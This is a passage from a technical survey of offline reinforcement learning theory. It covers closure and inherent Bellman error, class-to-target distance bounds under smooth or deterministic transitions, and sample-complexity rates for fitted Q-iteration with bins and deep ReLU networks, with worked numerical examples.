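These examples do not settle the conjecture of Chen and Jiang, because the special states never appear in the data, which makes the concentrability coefficient C infinite. Their transitions are also deterministic, and Foster and colleagues point out that no family of deterministic problems could settle the conjecture, since minimising the Bellman residual succeeds for such problems when F contains Q* and C is finite. Their own construction therefore needs random transitions.

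### Closure is sufficient but not necessary

The lower bounds prove that realizability and concentrability together are not sufficient for learning, but they do not prove that closure is necessary. Chen and Jiang noted when they stated the conjecture that a lower bound would show that some stronger condition is needed, and that closure is only one candidate.

Deterministic transitions are another candidate, as the two-state example illustrates. A stronger coverage condition also works. Foster and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang that needs only realizability if no transition probability P(s' | s, a) exceeds a constant times the probability of s' in the data. The hard family violates this condition because unplanted states lead to Z, which the data omit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) notes that the condition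 is stronger than even covering the distributions of all policies, so the method replaces closure with another strong assumption.

Some later papers overstate the lower bounds. Lee and Ryu justify assuming closure by saying that earlier work had ruled out polynomial sample complexity without it. Foster and colleagues proved only that realizability and concentrability alone are not enough for a polynomial guarantee, and Xie and Jiang's method has a polynomial guarantee without closure.

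Realizability also does not imply zero inherent Bellman error, as the two-state class shows. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) distinguishes the two in a related setting, where a method corrects an existing value estimate using functions of a single learned score. The inherent Bellman error of this class is zero only if the distribution of the next score depends on the current state solely through the current score. When the score is trained on one-step errors, the paper's error bound contains a term proportional to the inherent Bellman error, which can remain even if the score predicts those errors perfectly.

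### When the data cover only one good policy

The bounds in which the loss grows linearly with the inherent Bellman error assume that the data cover every policy. Recorded data usually come from reasonably competent behaviour and omit much of what other policies would do. A more realistic goal is to do at least as well as any policy that the data do cover. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study this goal for linear classes and episodes of H steps. Their algorithm returns a policy whose expected shortfall against a comparison policy is at most

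(coverage of the comparison policy) × (a polynomial in d and H) × (√I + 1/√n),

where I is the inherent Bellman error and the coverage factor is larger when the data represent the comparison policy poorly. If I is 0.01, the term √I is 0.1. Reducing it to a tenth requires an inherent Bellman error a hundred times smaller, whereas a tenfold reduction would be enough if the data covered every policy.

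Ordinary value iteration is unsuitable here because it favours actions that look good only for lack of data. Golowich and Moitra instead judge each policy by the least favourable model consistent with the data. This requires evaluating many policies, so the class must be nearly closed under each policy's operator T^π as well as under T.

When I = 0, this holds for every policy π that is greedy for some linear function v. Let w be another linear function and t a small positive number. If there are no ties, π is also greedy for v + tw, so T(v + tw) - Tv = tP^πw (without discounting). Both updates on the left are linear, so P^πw is linear too. If the updates are only within I of linear functions, dividing by t gives an error bound of 2I/t, which is too large to be useful when t is very small.

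The algorithm deals with this by adding random noise of size σ to the coefficients before choosing the greedy action, so that small changes in the coefficients change the policy only gradually. The resulting error grows like I/σ, and the noise itself adds error of order σ. The sum is smallest when σ is about √I, which makes the total error of order √I.

No algorithm can improve on this rate in general. Golowich and Moitra prove a matching lower bound with two features, two steps and four actions, and explain the idea with a simpler example. In the last step, the reward is linear in the features, and two actions have feature vectors close to (1, 1) and (-1, 1). The data determine that the second coefficient is 1, but not whether the first is 1 or -1. Choosing between the two actions at random earns 1 on average in either case.

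Let I = 0.01, and let the second coordinates be 1.005 for one action and 0.995 for the other. A greedy learner that relies on the known coefficient picks the action with 1.005. If the unknown coefficient has the unfavourable sign, this action earns 0.005, and the learner loses almost the entire reward because of a difference no larger than the inherent Bellman error. Randomising avoids the loss in this state. The full construction adds states in which the second coordinates differ by larger amounts, up to about √I, so that choosing at random gives up reward the learner could have obtained. No amount of randomisation keeps the loss below the order of √I in all of these problems.

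The square root is specific to learning from a fixed dataset with partial coverage. Zanette and colleagues showed that an algorithm that collects its own data can keep the dependence on I linear. The comparison policy in the lower bound is also not optimal, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss could be linear in I when the data cover an optimal policy.

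## Bounding the error by the distance to a class of possible targets

The inherent Bellman error appears in every bound for a class that is not closed, but computing it requires the Bellman operator, which is unknown, and a single run does not reveal it either. Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) object in *On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks* that this error "could be uncontrollable in practice". The usual remedy is to replace the unknown set of targets, TF, with a larger known set.

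Let G be a class of functions that contains every target, such as all functions with a certain smoothness. The class-to-target distance is

d(G, F) = sup_{g in G} inf_{f in F} ‖f - g‖,

the distance from F to the member of G that F approximates worst. If TF ⊆ G, the supremum over G includes every target, so

d(TF, F) ≤ d(G, F).

Approximation theory bounds the right-hand side, which does not involve T, for polynomials, Fourier series, wavelets and neural networks. Knowledge of the decision process is needed only to show that TF lies in G.

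### The objection to an external class

Munos and Szepesvári note that regression researchers usually judge a function class by its distance from a fixed reference class, typically a class of smooth functions. They call this measure inadequate for fitted value iteration because the iterates can diverge even when F approximates the optimal value function with zero error. They define the inherent Bellman error to avoid this problem.

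The objection is correct if G contains the solution but not the intermediate targets. In the two-state example, if G contains only the optimal values, its distance from F is zero, but the targets lie outside G, so the inequality does not apply. If G is large enough to contain all the targets, the distance is infinite, and the bound correctly allows for divergence. The distance is therefore useful only with a proof that TF ⊆ G, which has to come from properties of the rewards and transitions.

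### Smooth rewards and transitions

Munos and Szepesvári give such a proof in section 7 of the same paper. They assume that nearby states have similar rewards and similar distributions over next states. In the simplest case, for any two states s_1 and s_2 and any action a,

|r(s_1, a) - r(s_2, a)| ≤ L_r |s_1 - s_2|,

‖P(· | s_1, a) - P(· | s_2, a)‖ ≤ L_P |s_1 - s_2|.

The norm in the second line is the total variation, the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states, and is at most 2.

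Take any Q with values between -V_max and V_max, and let V(s') be its largest value at the next state s'. Then

|(TQ)(s_1, a) - (TQ)(s_2, a)| ≤ L_r |s_1 - s_2| + γ |Σ_{s'} V(s') [P(s' | s_1, a) - P(s' | s_2, a)]|.

The sum is at most V_max times the total variation, so the whole difference is at most L|s_1 - s_2|, where

L = L_r + γ V_max L_P.

Every target is Lipschitz in the state with constant L, so moving the state by a distance x changes the target by at most Lx. This holds even if Q is arbitrarily rough, because two nearby states lead to almost the same mixture of next states and therefore almost the same average of V. G can therefore be the class of all functions that are bounded by V_max and L-Lipschitz in the state for each action. Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026), in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, apply the same argument to continuous actions,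 where the targets are smooth in the action because the rewards and transitions are.

By this argument, the update of every bounded function lies in G, whether or not the function belongs to F, much as T maps every bounded function to a linear one in a linear decision process. A user can therefore enlarge F, within the bound V_max, without enlarging G, so adding functions to F never increases d(G, F), just as in ordinary regression.

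The inherent Bellman error does not have this property, so the bound and the quantity it bounds can change in opposite directions. In the one-state problem with Tq = 0.9q, let G be all the numbers from 0 to 10. Adding 10 to the class {0, 1} reduces the class-to-target distance from 9 to 4.5 but raises the inherent Bellman error from 0.1 to 1.

### How loose the bound can be

Fan and colleagues explicitly assume that Tf belongs to G for every f in F (their Assumption 4.2). Their F consists of ReLU networks, built from units that output max(0, x), with a separate network for each action. Their G consists of compositions of Hölder-smooth functions. Hölder smoothness with exponent β generalises the Lipschitz condition. For β ≤ 1, it limits the change in a function between s_1 and s_2 to a constant times |s_1 - s_2|^β, and for larger β it also restricts the derivatives.

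They show that this holds if the rewards and the probability density of the next state are both Hölder smooth in the current state, with exponent β and constant H. Differentiating under the integral then gives every target the same exponent and a constant of at most H(1 + V_max). The density must be smooth at every next state, which is a stronger requirement than Munos and Szepesvári's total-variation condition, but it also gives control over derivatives. The assumption can also hold if the density depends on the current state and action only through suitable features, because every target is then the reward plus a function of those features.

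The proof moves from the inherent Bellman error to the class-to-target distance in equation (6.7), which says

a_F² = sup_{g in G} inf_{f in F} ‖f - g‖_σ² ≤ sup_{g in G} inf_{f in F} ‖f - g‖_∞².

The equality should be an inequality, because under Assumption 4.2 every target belongs to G, but G may also contain functions that are not targets. The mistake does not affect the theorem, which needs only an upper bound on a_F, but it could lead a reader to treat the distance as an estimate of a_F.

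The difference can be large. Suppose the state s is a number between 0 and 1 and there is only one action. The next state is drawn from the distribution ν_1 with probability s and from ν_0 otherwise, and the expected reward is 0.1s. Every target is then a straight line in s, so the class F of straight lines with values within V_max is closed and a_F = 0. Now let γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, so that V_max = 10, and let the total variation between ν_0 and ν_1 be 0.1. Then L = 1, and G contains the V-shaped function |s - 1/2|. Every straight line differs from this function by at least 0.25 somewhere, so the distance in the largest-difference norm is at least 0.25. Multiplying by 180 gives a loss bound of at least 45, even though F has no approximation error.

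The second step in (6.7) replaces the weighted norm with the largest difference. This is convenient because the largest difference does not depend on the data distribution σ, and because the network approximation theorem that Fan and colleagues use is stated in that norm. But the step can loosen the bound further, and it does so substantially for targets with jumps. If the functions in F are constant on each of m equal bins and a target jumps by 1 in the middle of a bin, the largest error is at least 0.5 for every m. With uniformly distributed data, the root-mean-square error is only 0.5/√m, or 0.05 with 100 bins.

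Nguyen-Tang and colleagues consider Fan and colleagues' smoothness assumption relatively strong and use a Besov class for G instead. Besov smoothness measures how much a function varies on average over the state space, so G can contain functions with jumps or functions whose smoothness varies from place to place. The wider class makes the inclusion easier to satisfy, but it can't reduce the distance to a given F, because the supremum is taken over more functions.

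### An example with equal bins

Suppose that the states in the data are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that F consists of functions that are constant on each of m equal bins, with separate values for each action. Let R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and L_r = L_P = 0.1. Then V_max = 10, and the Lipschitz constant of the targets is

L = 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 1.

A target varies by at most 1/m within a bin of width 1/m, so the constant halfway between its smallest and largest values there is within 1/(2m) of the target throughout the bin. No constant gets closer than this to a straight line of slope 1, so d(G, F) = 1/(2m) in the largest-difference norm.

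With unlimited data, least squares returns the average of the target over each bin, which is also within 1/(2m) of the target. With m = 100, the one-step error is at most 0.005, and the regression part of the loss is at most 180 × 0.005 = 0.9, in a problem with values up to 10. This bound does not include the concentrability coefficient φ because it is based on the largest error. The root-mean-square distance is smaller, at 1/(m√12), or about 0.0029, but it gives a loss bound of 0.52φ, which is lower than 0.9 only if φ is below √3.

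An L_P of 0.1 is a strong assumption, because it means that moving from one end of the interval to the other changes the distribution of the next state by a total variation of only 0.1, out of a possible 2. Suppose instead that the next state is the current state plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1. The total variation between two normal distributions whose means differ by a small x is about 0.8x divided by their standard deviation, so the guaranteed L_P is about 8.

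| Setting | L | One-step error, 100 bins | Loss bound, 100 bins | Bins for a loss bound of 9% of V_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, L_P = 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 100 |
| γ = 0.99, L_P = 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 990 | 11,000 |
| γ = 0.9, L_P = 8 | 72 | 0.36 | 65 | 7,200 |

Raising γ to 0.99 makes the targets steeper and increases the multiplier on their error. Relative to V_max, which rises from 10 to 100, the loss bound grows by a factor of 110.

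### Balancing the bins against the data

With finite data, the number of bins involves the same trade-off as the number of cells in the earlier regression example. Suppose there are n transitions per action and the labels again have a standard deviation of 4.5. In the setting with L = 1, the mean squared one-step error is then at most about

1/(12m²) + 20.25m/n.

This is smallest when m is about (n/121.5)^{1/3}. The root-mean-square error is then 1/(2m), or about 2.5n^{-1/3}. With a million transitions, the best choice is about 20 bins, which gives an error of 0.025. With about 120 million transitions, the best choice is 100 bins, and the error falls to 0.005.

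At this rate, reducing the error to a tenth requires a thousand times as much data. A fixed class that contained all its targets would need only a hundred times as much. The rate gets worse with more state dimensions because covering an r-dimensional cube takes m^r bins, and the same calculation gives an error of order n^{-1/(r+2)}. With ten dimensions, the same reduction would require 10^12 times as much data. Fan and colleagues obtain the same rate with neural networks, up to logarithmic factors, and no regression method can improve on the exponent for the class of Lipschitz functions as a whole.

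Munos and Szepesvári use growing classes of this kind to make the algorithm consistent, which it may not be with a fixed class. Their sequence of classes F_1, F_2, … is universal, meaning that for every Lipschitz constant (and every Hölder exponent up to 1), the distance from the smooth functions to F_j tends to zero. If the pseudo-dimension of the classes grows more slowly than j and the concentrability coefficient is finite, their Corollary 4 shows that a large enough class, with enough samples and rounds, achieves any desired loss and failure probability. The user can run the algorithm without knowing L_r, L_P or the exponent, but then cannot calculate in advance how many bins or polynomial terms are enough for a given accuracy.

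Classical approximation families such as polynomials are unbounded, but the inclusion requires |Q| ≤ V_max, so Munos and Szepesvári truncate each function at V_max and -V_max. Truncation never moves a function further from a target that lies within these limits. Finding the best truncated function is computationally hard, even for a linear class, so they suggest fitting an untruncated function first and then truncating it. They leave open whether similar consistency results hold for decision processes that are not smooth.

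### Deterministic transitions

The smoothing argument fails if each state and action lead to a single next state h(s, a). The distributions of the next states from s_1 and s_2 are then single points, and their total variation is 2 whenever these points differ, even if they are very close. No finite L_P exists unless h is constant over each connected part of the state space. The target is

(Tf)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max_{a'} f(h(s, a), a'),

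so any roughness in f passes into the target.

Bins perform badly on this measure. Let h(s) = min(2s, 1) for every action, and let f alternate between 10 and -10 from each bin to the next. In the first half of the interval, h maps each bin onto two neighbouring bins. With γ = 0.9, the target jumps by 18 in the middle of each of these bins, so any constant misses it by at least 9 somewhere in the bin. In the largest-difference norm, the inherent Bellman error is at least 9 for every m, so adding bins does not help. An actual run may never produce such a function, but the inherent Bellman error covers every function in the class.

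Fan and colleagues argue that Assumption 4.2 can still hold for deterministic transitions. Because every ReLU network is Lipschitz, the maximum over actions is too, so composing it with a smooth h gives a function of the required kind. If h and the network have Lipschitz constants L_h and L_f, the target's constant is at most L_r + γL_hL_f. But L_f may grow with the size of the network. Fan and colleagues require each weight to be at most 1 in absolute value, but a large network can add up many copies of the same signal. Within this limit, a network with one input and two hidden layers of 100 units each can rise from 0 to 10 over a distance of 0.002, a slope of 5,000.

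This matters because their Theorem 4.4 requires the smoothness constants of G to stay fixed, while the networks' width, depth and number of non-zero weights may grow with n. Smooth rewards and a smooth h are therefore not enough to put the targets of all these networks in one fixed class. If G has to grow with F, enlarging F may increase d(G, F), and the bound loses the advantage of a fixed target class.

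One solution is to limit the slopes of the functions in F. Haußmann and colleagues show that T preserves a Lipschitz constant L_F if

L_r + γL_hL_F ≤ L_F.

If L_r is positive, this requires γL_h < 1. With L_r = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and L_h = 1, L_F = 1 is enough. Let F consist of continuous functions made of m straight segments of equal width, with slopes between -1 and 1 and values within V_max. Every target is then 1-Lipschitz, and interpolating it linearly between the segment endpoints gives a member of F within 1/(2m) of it. With 100 segments, the approximation error is therefore at most 0.005, the same bound as for 100 bins with smooth random transitions.

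The limit on slopes also helps when the data do not cover the states that a policy visits. A deterministic policy may steer every trajectory to one exact state, which makes the concentrability coefficient infinite for uniformly distributed data. But the difference between a fitted function and its target is 2-Lipschitz, so if it is large at one point, it is also sizable nearby. If its root-mean-square size under uniform data is 0.005, its largest value is at most about 0.053. The loss bound is then about 9.6, much weaker than 0.9 but still finite. Haußmann and colleagues use this idea to prove guarantees for deterministic dynamics with continuous states and actions.

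Limiting the slope no longer works when h spreads states apart too quickly. In the last example, L_h = 1.1 raises the required L_F from 1 to 10, and for L_h above 1.11 no finite L_F satisfies the condition. Even Q* may then fail to be Lipschitz, as in an example from Haußmann and colleagues where h(s) = min(2s, 1) and the reward is s. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 0 at s = 0 but already about 3.9 at s = 1/1024, because the state with the highest reward is only ten steps away. The ratio of value to distance grows without bound as s approaches 0, so the approximation error of a Lipschitz class need not vanish.

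The smoothness of the functions a run produces can be easier to control than that of a whole class. *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves by induction that each iterate is Lipschitz, bounding its constant in terms of the previous iterate's. For exact updates with deterministic transitions, the constants satisfy L_{k+1} ≤ L_r + γL_hL_k, so they stay finite for any fixed number of rounds. If L_r = 0.1, γ = 0.9, L_h = 2 and the starting function is zero, the bound is about 45 after ten rounds but about 7 × 10^11 after fifty. For the same bound to hold in fitted Q-iteration, the regression would also have to avoid making the function steeper.

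Another option is a rougher target class. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) gives conditions under which the Bellman operator preserves Hölder continuity with an exponent β of at most 1. For deterministic transitions on the unit interval, it is enough to replace L_h by L_h^β in the condition on L_F, so some positive β always works. With L_h = 2 and γ = 0.9, β has to be below 0.152, and the approximation error then shrinks very slowly as m grows. At β = 0.15, the error is of order m^{-0.15}, so increasing m from 100 to a million reduces it only by a factor of about four.

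Random disturbances restore the smoothing. *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (2026) studies continuous-time processes with noise in every direction of the state space. Taking the maximum over actions usually produces kinks, but averaging over the noise makes the target twice differentiable after one Bellman step, even if the starting function is a network with random weights. The resulting bound is useful only if the noise is substantial. In the bin example, reducing the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to 0.01 raises L from about 72 to about 720, and the bound on the one-step error with 100 bins rises to 3.6.

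## Rates for neural networks and the choice of network size

Neural networks can improve on the n^{-1/(r+2)} error of bins only when the targets have more structure than Lipschitz continuity in r state dimensions, such as dependence on only a few features of the state. To derive such rates, Fan and colleagues let the network grow with the number of transitions n. They bound the class-to-target distance d(G, F) for each network size, then choose the size that balances this distance against the estimation error.

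### Sparse networks and chains of smooth functions

Each hidden layer of a ReLU network forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each and replaces negative results with zero. The last layer returns a single weighted sum. Fan and colleagues bound the size of each weight. They also limit the number of non-zero weights, because the estimation error depends mainly on this number and only weakly on the total number of weights.

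Their target class G consists of compositions g_q ∘ … ∘ g_1. Each output of g_j depends on at most t_j of its inputs and is Hölder smooth in them with exponent β_j. An exponent of 2 means roughly that the first derivatives are Lipschitz. A composition with only one function is an ordinary smooth function of the state, with t_1 = r.

Longer chains can describe more structure. Suppose the state has ten coordinates, but the rewards and the distribution of the next state depend only on two weighted averages of them. Every target is then a function of these two averages, whatever Q-function the previous round returned. The first step of the chain computes the averages, and the second applies a smooth function to them, so t_2 = 2.

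### Approximating one smooth function

Fan and colleagues take their construction from Johannes Schmidt-Hieber's work on regression with ReLU networks. For a function of t inputs with smoothness β, it works roughly as follows:

1. Place about N grid points in the t-dimensional cube, so that neighbouring points are about N^{-1/t} apart.
2. At each grid point, take the Taylor polynomial of the function, using only derivatives of order below β. Within one grid spacing, its error is of order N^{-β/t}.
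3. Blend neighbouring polynomials, with weights that fall to zero at the next grid point.
4. Build each product in these formulas from small networks that multiply approximately.

ReLU networks cannot multiply exactly, but xy = ((x+y)² - x² - y²)/2, so they only need to approximate squares. A network can do this by composing a triangular function with itself. Each additional layer doubles the number of straight segments in the approximation to x² and divides its error by four. The required depth therefore grows only with the logarithm of the inverse error.

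For β ≤ 1, the Taylor polynomials are constants, so the network is close to a smoothed set of bins. The polynomials are more accurate when the function is smoother. With two inputs and N = 10,000, the grid spacing is 0.01, so the error is of order 0.01 for β = 1 and 0.0001 for β = 2.

The constants in the lemma are large. For functions of two inputs whose largest value and Lipschitz constant add up to at most 1, one setting of the lemma with N = 100 gives a network with 83 hidden layers of 1,800 units each, or about 266 million weights. The lemma guarantees an error of at most 0.36 for this network, while a piecewise-constant function on 100 square bins approximates the same functions to within 0.05. The construction is therefore useful for the exponents in its error rate, but not for choosing the number of layers.

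### How errors pass through a chain

Fan and colleagues approximate a chain by approximating each step with a network and connecting the networks. An error e in the output of one step changes the output of the next by at most a constant times e^{min(β,1)}, where β is the smoothness of the next step. If all later steps are Lipschitz, an early error grows only by constant factors. But if a later step behaves like a square root near zero, with β = 1/2, an error of 0.0001 can grow to order 0.01.

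The effective smoothness of step j is therefore

β*_j = β_j × min(β_{j+1}, 1) × … × min(β_q, 1),

and the approximation error of the whole chain is of order N^{-β*_j/t_j} for the worst step j. No step follows the last one, so β*_q = β_q. Theorem 4.4 as printed sets β*_q = 1 instead, but the proof uses β_q, and so do the paper's examples. For a single function of two inputs with β = 2, the printed value would give a rate of n^{-1/4} instead of n^{-1/3}.

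### Balancing size against data

A larger N reduces the approximation error but makes the class harder to fit. The logarithm of the covering number of these networks is at most roughly the number of non-zero weights times the depth times the logarithm of the width. The number of non-zero weights grows in proportion to N, and the depth only like log n. Up to constants and logarithms, the squared one-step error for a single smooth function is therefore

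N^{-2β/t} + N/n.

The two parts are equal when N = n^{t/(2β+t)}, which gives a one-step error of order n^{-β/(2β+t)}. Combining this with the error-propagation bound gives Theorem 4.4:

E_ρ|Q* - Q^{π_K}| ≤ C · φγ/(1-γ)² · |A| · (log n)^c · max_j n^{-β*_j/(2β*_j+t_j)} + 4γ^{K+1}R_max/(1-γ)².

Fan and colleagues describe the rate in the first term as the fastest of the rates for the individual steps, but the maximum gives the slowest. The constant C also hides a factor of V_max from the one-step bound, so the dependence on the horizon is at least 1/(1-γ)³. The factor |A|, however, can be reduced to √|A|, because the logarithm of the covering number is proportional to |A| and the proof takes its square root.

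Dimension and structure have a large effect on the rate even when β = 1:

| Targets | One-step error | Data needed to halve it | N for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two state dimensions | n^{-1/4} | 16 times as much | 1,000 |
| Ten state dimensions | n^{-1/12} | 4,096 times as much | 100,000 |
| Additive, any number of dimensions | n^{-1/3} | 8 times as much | 100 |

An additive target is a sum of functions that each depend on one coordinate. The first step in the chain applies these functions, so t_1 = 1, and the second adds their outputs, which a network can do exactly. The number of dimensions then affects only the constants.

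Additivity is a strong condition because the target in every round must be additive. It is enough for the rewards to be additive and the probability density of the next state to be a sum of terms that each depend on only one coordinate of the current state. This would happen, for example, if a coordinate chosen at random determined the next state. Additive rewards and coordinates that evolve independently are not enough. If the best next value is s'_1 s'_2, its expectation is a product of a function of s_1 and a function of s_2 rather than a sum.

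The number of rounds K also has to grow with n, though slowly. With n = 1,000,000 and a rate of n^{-1/4}, γ^K falls to that rate after about 33 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 344 for γ = 0.99. Since Fan and colleagues draw a new batch of n transitions in each round, the 344 rounds use 344 million transitions.

### Choosing the wrong size

The theorem sets N from the smoothness and the number of relevant inputs, which a user rarely knows. The next table shows how much a wrong guess increases the error bound for n = 1,000,000 and β = 1. It gives the square root of N^{-2/t} + N/n, omitting all constants and logarithms.

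| Targets | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (t = 1) | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| Two relevant inputs | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.32 |
| Ten relevant inputs | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

A user who chooses the network size for ten relevant inputs when only two are relevant gets an error seven times as large as necessary. Having fewer relevant inputs does not help, because almost all of the error comes from the size of the network. Choosing too small a network when ten inputs are relevant increases the error by a smaller factor, since the error is large at every size.

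If each round uses a new batch, the user can choose the network size by holding out part of the batch and keeping the size with the lowest loss on that part. Label noise adds the same expected amount to the loss at every size, so the comparison favours the size with the smaller one-step error. The theorem instead assumes the user fixes the right size in advance.

### Rougher targets and a single dataset

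Nguyen-Tang and colleagues take G to be a Besov class. Deep networks have an advantage over bins for such targets because they can concentrate their pieces where the function changes quickly. Estimators that are linear in the labels with a fixed design, such as kernel methods, cannot match the networks' rate.

Let α be the Besov smoothness and d the number of state and action dimensions together. To bring the one-step error below ε, the theorem requires a sample size of order

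ε^{-2-2d/α},

up to logarithms, compared with ε^{-2-d/α} per round for Fan and colleagues. For d = α = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 8. In return, the algorithm uses the same dataset in every round.

As in the bounds of Munos and Szepesvári, reusing data reduces the total sample size when the horizon is long, but here only for very smooth targets. With h = 1/(1-γ) and ε now the loss of the final policy, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues list total sample sizes proportional to h^{4+4d/α} ε^{-2-2d/α} for their result, with reuse, and h^{5+2d/α} ε^{-2-d/α} for the earlier one, without it. Ignoring logarithms and coverage, reuse needs less data if h^{1-2d/α} exceeds ε^{-d/α}. For h = 100 and ε = 0.001, this requires α > 3.5d. The paper's own condition is much easier to satisfy because it compares log(1/ε) with h, whereas the algebra gives log h.

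The theorem also requires α > d/min(p, 2), where the Besov parameter p controls how spiky the functions may be. In two dimensions, α must therefore be greater than 1, which excludes functions that are merely Lipschitz. In ten dimensions, α must be greater than 5. The sample size never grows faster than ε^{-6}, but only because this condition rules out the harder cases.

The network has about log n layers, and Nguyen-Tang and colleagues summarise its number of non-zero weights as O(n^{2/5}). In the full theorem, the exponent depends on α/d, and 2/5 is only its upper limit. For α = d the exponent is 0.3, so the user still has to know the smoothness to choose the network size.

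### What remains with unlimited data

The rates above tend to zero because the network grows with the data. Analyses that fix the function class or allow imperfect training have additional error terms that do not vanish.

| Analysis | Closure assumption | Data | What remains as n grows, after enough rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Every update of a network is a chain in G | New batch each round | Nothing if the network grows as prescribed |
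| Nguyen-Tang and colleagues | Every update of a network lies in a Besov ball | One dataset, reused | Nothing if the network grows as prescribed |
| Gaur and colleagues | Some network is close to every bounded function | New batch each round, from a simulator | Approximation error and part of the optimisation error |
| Haußmann and colleagues | Exact closure for the stated rates | New batch each round, which may depend on earlier rounds | Approximation and optimisation errors when closure or training is imperfect |

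Gaur and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer, for which they can analyse the training as well as the fit. On a given dataset, each ReLU unit is active at some data points and zero at the others. For a fixed pattern of active points, the unit's output is linear in its weights, so the squared loss over a fixed list of patterns is convex and gradient descent can find its minimum. The full list is usually too long, so the algorithm draws patterns at random, which adds an error ε_D. Gaur and colleagues expect ε_D to be negligible in practice.

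Their theorem needs a number of transitions of order ε^{-2}(1-γ)^{-4}, and the required number of gradient steps per round grows in the same way. The final loss is then at most

ε + 2φγ/(1-γ)² · (√ε_bias + ε_D).

The exponent of ε does not depend on the dimension because the function class is fixed. A class that is too small for a high-dimensional target instead has a large ε_bias, which more data does not reduce.

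The assumption that defines ε_bias is stronger than the proof needs. It requires the networks to approximate every bounded function, under every data distribution, with a mean squared error of at most ε_bias. Suppose we assign the values 0 and V_max at random to far more points than the network has weights. The network can do little better than predict V_max/2 everywhere, so ε_bias is at least about V_max²/4 and the bound is useless. The proof applies the assumption only to the targets TQ_{k-1}, so we can replace √ε_bias with the inherent Bellman error and keep the rest of the theorem.

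### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, the usual coverage condition fails. A greedy policy picks a single action in each state, and data spread over all actions almost never contain it, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite. Haußmann and colleagues avoid this by comparing the greedy policy with one that picks a random action within a distance w of the greedy action.

With d action dimensions, the blurred policy has a coefficient of order w^{-d}. If the gap between the fitted function and its target is L-Lipschitz in the action, blurring changes it by at most Lw. Let a be the root-mean-square one-step error in the data. Up to constants, the average error under the greedy policy is then at most

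a w^{-d/2} + Lw.

The best w makes this sum of order a^{2/(d+2)}. For a closed class of fixed size, a falls like n^{-1/2}, so the policy's loss falls like n^{-1/(d+2)}, up to logarithmic factors. With six action dimensions, halving the loss takes 256 times as much data, compared with 4 times for finitely many actions. If the gap also has a Lipschitz gradient in the action, the rate improves to n^{-2/(d+4)}, and halving the loss takes 32 times as much data.

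Under deterministic transitions, the analysis has to blur the state too, so the exponent includes both state and action dimensions. Haußmann and colleagues prove lower bounds with the same exponents, although for deterministic transitions the bound covers only learners that restart from spread-out states. To see why the bound holds for actions, suppose that one of about w^{-d} small regions contains actions that are better by an amount of order w. Checking each region takes about w^{-2} samples, so a learner with far fewer than w^{-(d+2)} samples will probably miss the good region and lose an amount of order w.

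The effect of approximation error is also harder to reduce in this setting. Their one-step bound contains three times the approximation error and twice the optimisation error, and both are raised to the power 2/(d+2). With six action dimensions (d = 6), the power is 1/4, so halving the loss that remains with unlimited data requires reducing these errors sixteenfold.

The argument requires a bound on the slopes of every function the regression might return, and smooth targets do not guarantee one. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) makes this point in a setting where each action is a function and the targets depend on the action through a few numerical scores. Its rate for ReLU networks therefore includes a separate condition on the networks' slopes, which may grow as a power of 1/ε as the approximation error ε shrinks.

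### Dependent data and other recent rates

Fan and colleagues assume independent transitions, but replay data come from trajectories, so their transitions are correlated. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) extends Fan and colleagues' analysis to fully connected networks and to data whose dependence decays exponentially with time. The dependence adds a dimension penalty to the exponent of the convergence rate, because correlated transitions provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

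Their proof covers minibatches that keep transitions in time order and contain no duplicates, so it does not cover the standard deep Q-network, which samples transitions with replacement. The target class also allows inputs that lie on a low-dimensional set within a larger space, such as a hundred sensor readings determined by two joint angles. As in Fan and colleagues' analysis, every Bellman update must belong to the target class.

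Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in "Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models", avoid an explicit closure assumption by first learning models of the rewards and transitions. With smoothness α, d_x state dimensions and d_a action dimensions, their error in estimating Q* is of order n^{-α/(2d_x+d_a+2α)}, where n is the total amount of data. State dimensions count twice because the transition model has to learn a distribution over next states and how it depends on current ones. Their lower bound for any method has d_x in place of 2d_x. For α = 1, two state dimensions and one action dimension, halving the error takes 128 times as much data under the upper bound and 32 times as much under the lower bound.

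The smoothness of Q* follows from assuming that the reward and transition densities are smooth. The same assumption makes the Bellman update of every bounded function smooth, so a large enough network class would be approximately closed under the update. Dropping the closure assumption therefore gains less in this setting than it seems to.

*Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that for some decision processes, networks can approximate the Q-function without their size growing exponentially with the dimension. This result establishes approximate realizability but does not give a sample-size rate. Fitted Q-iteration also needs good approximations to the intermediate targets.

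### Training the network

Fan and colleagues and Nguyen-Tang and colleagues assume that each regression finds the exact least-squares minimiser. Haußmann and colleagues allow the training loss to stay above its minimum. If it is 0.01 above, the optimisation error is √0.01 = 0.1, which can add 0.2 to the one-step error. For γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the multiplier of 180 raises this to 36, although no policy can lose more than 20. The gap between the training loss and its minimum is also hard to measure, because the minimum loss of a deep network is generally unknown.

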